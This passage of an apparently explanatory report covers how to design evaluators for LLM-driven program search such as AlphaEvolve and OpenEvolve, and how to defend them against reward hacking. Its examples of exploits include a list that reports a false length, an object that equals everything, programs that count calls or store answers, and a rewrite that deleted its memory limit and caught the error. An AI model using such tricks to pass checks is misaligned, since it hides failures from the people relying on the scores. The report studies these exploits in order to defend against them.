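The evaluator also needs a rule for programs that fail a check. Google Cloud recommends penalties that shrink as a program gets closer to meeting the requirement, because these guide the search better than plain rejection. But in its advice on reward hacking, it warns that AlphaEvolve may favor programs that violate a requirement if the gain in score exceeds the penalty, as in the earlier hyperplane example. To be safe, the penalty's weight must exceed the largest possible performance gain divided by the smallest possible violation. If a violation of 0.1 can raise performance by up to 0.3, for example, the weight has to be above 3. If the largest possible gain is unknown, rejecting the program is safer.

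Google Cloud suggests two further checks, both untested. The first runs each program twice on the same input and compares the answers. This would catch a program that counts its calls and changes its answer the second time, but it would also reject legitimate algorithms that use randomness, unless the evaluator fixes their seed. The second treats a program that finishes in microseconds as suspect, since it may have stored the answers. This works only for slow tasks, because a correct median function also takes about a microsecond on a list of three numbers.

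### Isolating the scoring code

Google Cloud advises users to put the scoring code in a separate file that the language model cannot see. It also recommends rejecting any candidate that uses Python features such as `os`, `inspect` and `exec`, which could let the candidate read files or interfere with the program that runs it.

These measures would not have stopped the list that returned a false length, because it used none of the listed features and the model could have written it without reading the scoring code. A stronger defence is to run the candidate in a separate process and accept only text from it.

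```python
text = run_in_separate_process(candidate, test_input)
points = json.loads(text)   # builds an ordinary list
score = len(points)
```

Here `json.loads` creates an ordinary list from the text, so `len` counts the ten points it contains. The object that equals everything would fail too, because a number read from text is an ordinary number. If starting a process takes 50 milliseconds, starting one for each of 50 tests on 1,000 candidates adds about 42 minutes, while starting one per candidate adds less than a minute.

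A less obvious drawback of hiding the scoring code is that it can deprive agents of useful information. In the signal-filtering experiments by Ai and colleagues, agents that could read the scoring code also did somewhat better on new signals of the same kind. Nobody has measured how much real improvement OpenEvolve would lose or gain from hiding it.

### Enforcing the editable region

OpenEvolve can ask the model for small edits or for a complete new version of the file. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends starting with small edits because complete rewrites led to more exploits and subtler ones. It gives examples but no counts. In one example, the task was to place language models on processors with limited memory. A rewritten program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error, and continued without a limit.

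Poudel and colleagues found that small edits can change the locked code outside the markers, at least in the version of OpenEvolve they used, although other authors assume they cannot. The evaluator should therefore also compare the locked code with the original, which takes almost no compute.

Deciding where to put the markers is harder. Cheng and colleagues evolved a team of AI agents that writes software, and lowered the team's score each time a language model spotted a failure in its work. The original team completed 40% of its programming tasks. This rose to 47% when the search could change the agents' roles and communication, and to 53% in a second search that could add new ways of checking the work. In a third search, which could also change the number and types of agents, it fell to 30%. That search had removed the agent that verified the work, which also removed the verification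 failures that lowered the score. Letting the search edit less of the code would have prevented this, but excluding all the verification code would also have ruled out the best result.

### Fixed random seeds

Many evaluators use random numbers, for example to generate test inputs or to train a small model. Google Cloud recommends fixing the seed, which determines the random numbers, so that the same program always gets the same score. Fixed seeds also make failures easier to reproduce and ensure that candidates face the same conditions.

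Fixing the seed also turns a random test into a fixed one. If the median evaluator generates 20 lists from seed 7, every candidate in the run gets the same 20 lists, and the search can fit them just as it can fit lists that a person wrote. Luck also becomes harder to notice. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good candidates, the winner's false lead of about 6.5% would disappear on average if someone reran it with a new seed. Rerunning it with the old seed would reproduce the lead every time, which would falsely reassure anyone checking the result.

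Along with its advice on seeds, Google Cloud recommends validating the winners on held-out data after the experiment. Without this validation, fixed seeds can hide overfitting to those seeds. The validation also has to use new seeds, or some of the luck that raised the winners' original scores will also raise their validation scores.

### Several seeds per evaluation

Averaging over several seeds reduces the effect of luck during the search, as Kramár and colleagues did in their AlphaEvolve search for probes. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends taking the median score from several evaluations, but doesn't compare searches with and without this step.

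It does show that noise can keep a search from making any progress. One task was to improve the rules that control network traffic, tested in a simulator where start times varied randomly by up to 10 milliseconds. GEPA, which accepts a new program only if it does better on a small sample, rejected 89% to 97% of proposals. All three of its runs with GPT-5 ended with exactly the human-designed baseline's score of 69.0, while OpenEvolve averaged 92.2. The authors think OpenEvolve's diverse population averaged out the noise, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

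The time added by repeating evaluations depends on the evaluator. In a search by Cheng and colleagues for better ways to compress a language model, 200 iterations took about 12 hours, mostly because each evaluation compressed and tested the whole model. Running each evaluation three times would take about 36 hours.

Repeating only the promising results takes fewer evaluations than repeating all of them. If a search evaluates 1,000 candidates once and then runs the best 50 nine more times, it needs 450 extra evaluations, compared with 9,000 for rerunning all 1,000. The new score should use only the nine later runs, because the 50 were chosen for their first scores, which are therefore probably too high.

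### Fresh and rotating tests

Testing every candidate on new inputs would make a lookup table of earlier answers useless, but candidates would then be scored on different tests. A program that is right on 80% of inputs will score between about 69% and 91% on most random sets of 50. A program tested on an easy set could keep its place in the archive for the rest of the run, so new tests would reduce some overfitting but make selection depend more on luck.

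A compromise is to keep the tests fixed for a while, then change them and rescore the archive. With 100 programs in the archive and new tests every 100 iterations, a run of 1,000 iterations would need 900 extra evaluations, almost doubling the total. Changing the tests only at iterations 125, 250 and 500 would add 300.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a similar search. It divides the run into periods and keeps the scoring rules fixed within each one. When a rule changes, the search erases the scores that depended on the old rule, and it rescores an old program only if it returns to that program. The gaps between changes grow longer, which limits the total computation.

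One of their experiments changed the tasks rather than the evaluator. An agent wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. One group of searches always scored these functions on walking, while the other added an obstacle that grew larger over time. The researchers then tested the functions on jumping, which neither group had used. All five searches with the changing task produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five with the fixed task, and the average score was 0.365 instead of 0.306. The changing task used about 11% more tokens. With five searches in each group, the difference in jumping could easily be chance. The tasks also became harder as they changed, so any benefit may have come from the added difficulty rather than the novelty.

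### Less detailed feedback

*Let the Barbarians In* compared three levels of feedback on the spot-instance problem. The model received the total cost, the five worst cases, or a full breakdown for every case.

| Feedback | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Total cost only | 7.7% |
| Five worst cases | 13.0% |
| Full breakdown | 10.2% |

The authors conclude that too much detail can lead to overfitting, but the figures don't establish this because the paper doesn't report results for visible and held-out cases separately. A long breakdown might instead distract the model. The 2.8-point difference between the last two rows could also be noise, since OpenEvolve's final costs on this problem varied by about 2.5% to 4% between identical runs.

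The effect also depends on the setting. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' study did at least as well with one bit of feedback as with full scores, but in the IBM repair loop, hiding the tests reduced the number of correct patches as well as wrong ones. Showing a few of the worst cases is a reasonable starting point, though only one comparison on one problem supports it. A stricter option is a reusable holdout, which limits what the search can learn from a second set of tests.

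### Tests written to break the current candidates

Someone who reads the middle-element program can see that it never averages two numbers, and would try a list of even length. A language model can do the same. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program must find how far each street lantern has to shine to light a whole street. One wrong program checks the gaps between lanterns and the gap at the end of the street, but not the gap at the start. It passes the public tests. A test writer who has read the code can expose the error by putting all the lanterns near the end of the street. With a street of length 10 and lanterns at 8 and 9, the program answers 1, but the right answer is 8.

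Most experiments with this idea train the language model, whereas OpenEvolve leaves the model unchanged and evolves the program. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two models against each other in *Code-A1*. The code model earned rewards for passing tests, and the test model for writing tests that the code failed. The researchers checked every test against a correct reference solution. The table gives the average score on three coding benchmarks for three model sizes.

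| Model size | No extra training | Trained on human-written tests | Trained against the test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51.2% | 56.2% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion | 60.8% | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

The generated tests were 0.4 to 1.0 points better than the human-written ones. When the test model couldn't read the code, the smallest model's average fell from 57.0% to 55.0%, below the result with human-written tests. The system also kept a list of tests that earlier programs had failed, and removing the list lowered the average to 55.8%. An evolutionary search could keep a similar list, so that a later edit doesn't bring back an old bug.

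Adapting the tests continuously may matter less. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed set of tests from the finished test model, the smallest model still reached 56.8%. They also tried a setup closer to code search, in which an untrained code model wrote several programs and they used generated tests to pick the best. The average rose from 60.8% for single programs to 65.1% with tests from an untrained model and 65.8% with tests from the trained one, so most of the benefit came from having extra tests to choose with.

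Tang and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model both to write such tests and to repair programs that failed them. It solved an average of 34.7% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with roughly 23% to 25% for earlier methods using the same base model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tests, because the model was also trained to repair programs and to predict what code will do.

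### When the generated tests are wrong

A test needs a correct expected answer, and language models often get it wrong. Even after training, Wang and colleagues' test model wrote correct tests only about 27% to 37% of the time, depending on its size. These are small models, and current ones should do much better, but even if 95% of generated tests are right, a set of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong test. A correct program would fail that test, while a program with a special case for it would pass, so the search would favour the wrong program.

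A reference solution solves this problem if one exists. A search for faster code often has one, because the seed program is usually correct but slow. The evaluator can generate new inputs, run the seed on them, and use its answers as the expected outputs. Running the seed takes time, and any bug in the seed becomes part of the tests.

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) tests programs on difficult inputs that need no expected answers. A single model writes both the programs and the inputs, and an input counts against a program only if the program crashes or runs too long. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 41.7% to 46.7% on a set of contest problems. In a separate comparison, it scored 34.8% with these inputs and 30.7% with random ones. The paper doesn't explain why the full method scored lower here than in the first result. The model trained only on programs that also passed at least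 80% of a set of ordinary tests, so the method still needed known answers for those tests.

Crash tests miss errors that don't cause a crash, such as the middle-element program's wrong answer on [6, 10]. They can even favour a wrong program over a correct one. Given an empty list, the correct median function from earlier and the middle-element program both crash, but the lookup table returns 0. Huang and colleagues warn of a related exploit, in which a program hides its failures by catching every error.

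They also discard any input on which all the programs fail, because it is probably invalid. This is sensible when the programs are independent, but in an evolutionary search most candidates may share a bug inherited from one parent, and the rule would discard the input that reveals it.

Tang and colleagues give the repair model a generated test as a hint, but its reward depends only on a hidden set of reliable tests. The reward is zero if the repair breaks a test that the program used to pass. The equivalent in OpenEvolve would be to put generated tests in the prompt but leave them out of the score. Scoring would still require a reliable set of tests.

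### Evolving the evaluator

A language model that judges programs can also improve during the search. Iacob and colleagues' system evolves coding agents together with the reviewers that grade their work. A new reviewer replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. Without that fixed set, a reviewer could be selected for grading leniently.

The system also collects work that the previous reviewer accepted and rewards new reviewers for rejecting it. This favors reviewers that catch bad work the previous one missed, but it may also reward them for rejecting good work. The known examples limit that risk, because a reviewer that rejects everything would do badly on them.

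On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, the search used both the benchmark's own tests and the reviewer's grades. Its best coding agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a similar search with fixed evaluation. Both agents used GPT-6 Astra at its low-effort setting, which solved 68.8% without evolved code around it. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the difference was smaller, 71.7% versus 69.9%, but the search used fewer tokens.

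These gains are on held-out tasks, so the extra reviewer probably helped the agents in general. Iacob and colleagues don't report the gap between visible and held-out scores in each search, so we can't tell whether the reviewer reduced overfitting or just helped find better agents. The method also needs labelled examples of good and bad work, which many users won't have. Vesper's reviewer, by contrast, stayed the same throughout the search, and it didn't improve the results.

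### Choosing a finalist and testing it once

After the search, a three-way split of the tests separates choosing a program from measuring it:

1. The search uses the first set to score candidates.
2. The user runs a few finalists on the second set and picks the best.
3. The user runs that one program on the third set and reports the result.

The third set is necessary because the second one also produces a winner's curse. Suppose ten finalists are each right on 90% of inputs but fail on different ones. On 100 selection tests, the best of them will score about 95%. On 100 fresh tests, it will score about 90% on average, which is its true accuracy.

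Iacob and colleagues also divide their data into three parts. Their agents have access to results from the first part when they edit the code, and results from the second determine which agents survive. Both parts influence the search, so only the third is held out.

The seed program should be among the finalists. In the EvoTrace contest runs, about a quarter of the searches ended with a program that did worse on private tests than the seed. A selection set that included the seed could have caught the large losses. The other finalists should come from different islands or parts of the grid, because near-copies of one program have the same mistakes.

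The search cannot use tests that are set aside for selection or final evaluation. Detecting a fault that affects 1% of inputs takes about 300 random tests, so two separate sets of that size need 600. Producing them is easy with an input generator and a reference solution, but takes a lot of work if people write every test. Someone with few tests should probably give up the selection set first. Picking the program with the highest search score may mean missing a slightly better finalist, but without a final set there is no reliable estimate of how well the chosen program works.

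In systems studies, the feedback data and the final test data can overlap. On the spot-instance problem, Cheng and colleagues used 30% of the records for feedback during the search, to reduce overfitting, but then reported results on the full set, including that 30%. Their best program saved 7% more than the best published method. If, for example, it saved 10% more on the feedback records, it would have saved about 5.7% more on the rest. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends separate validation sets and a penalty for long programs, but doesn't test either.

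A program that exploits the evaluator will pass all three sets if the same code checks them, so the final test should use different checking code or, where possible, the real system. Barbarians usually scores programs in simulators, which are faster and cheaper than real systems. It suggests moving from simple simulators to more realistic ones and finally to the real system, mainly to save time. The last step would also expose a program that scores well only by exploiting the simulator, although the paper doesn't test the approach for that purpose.
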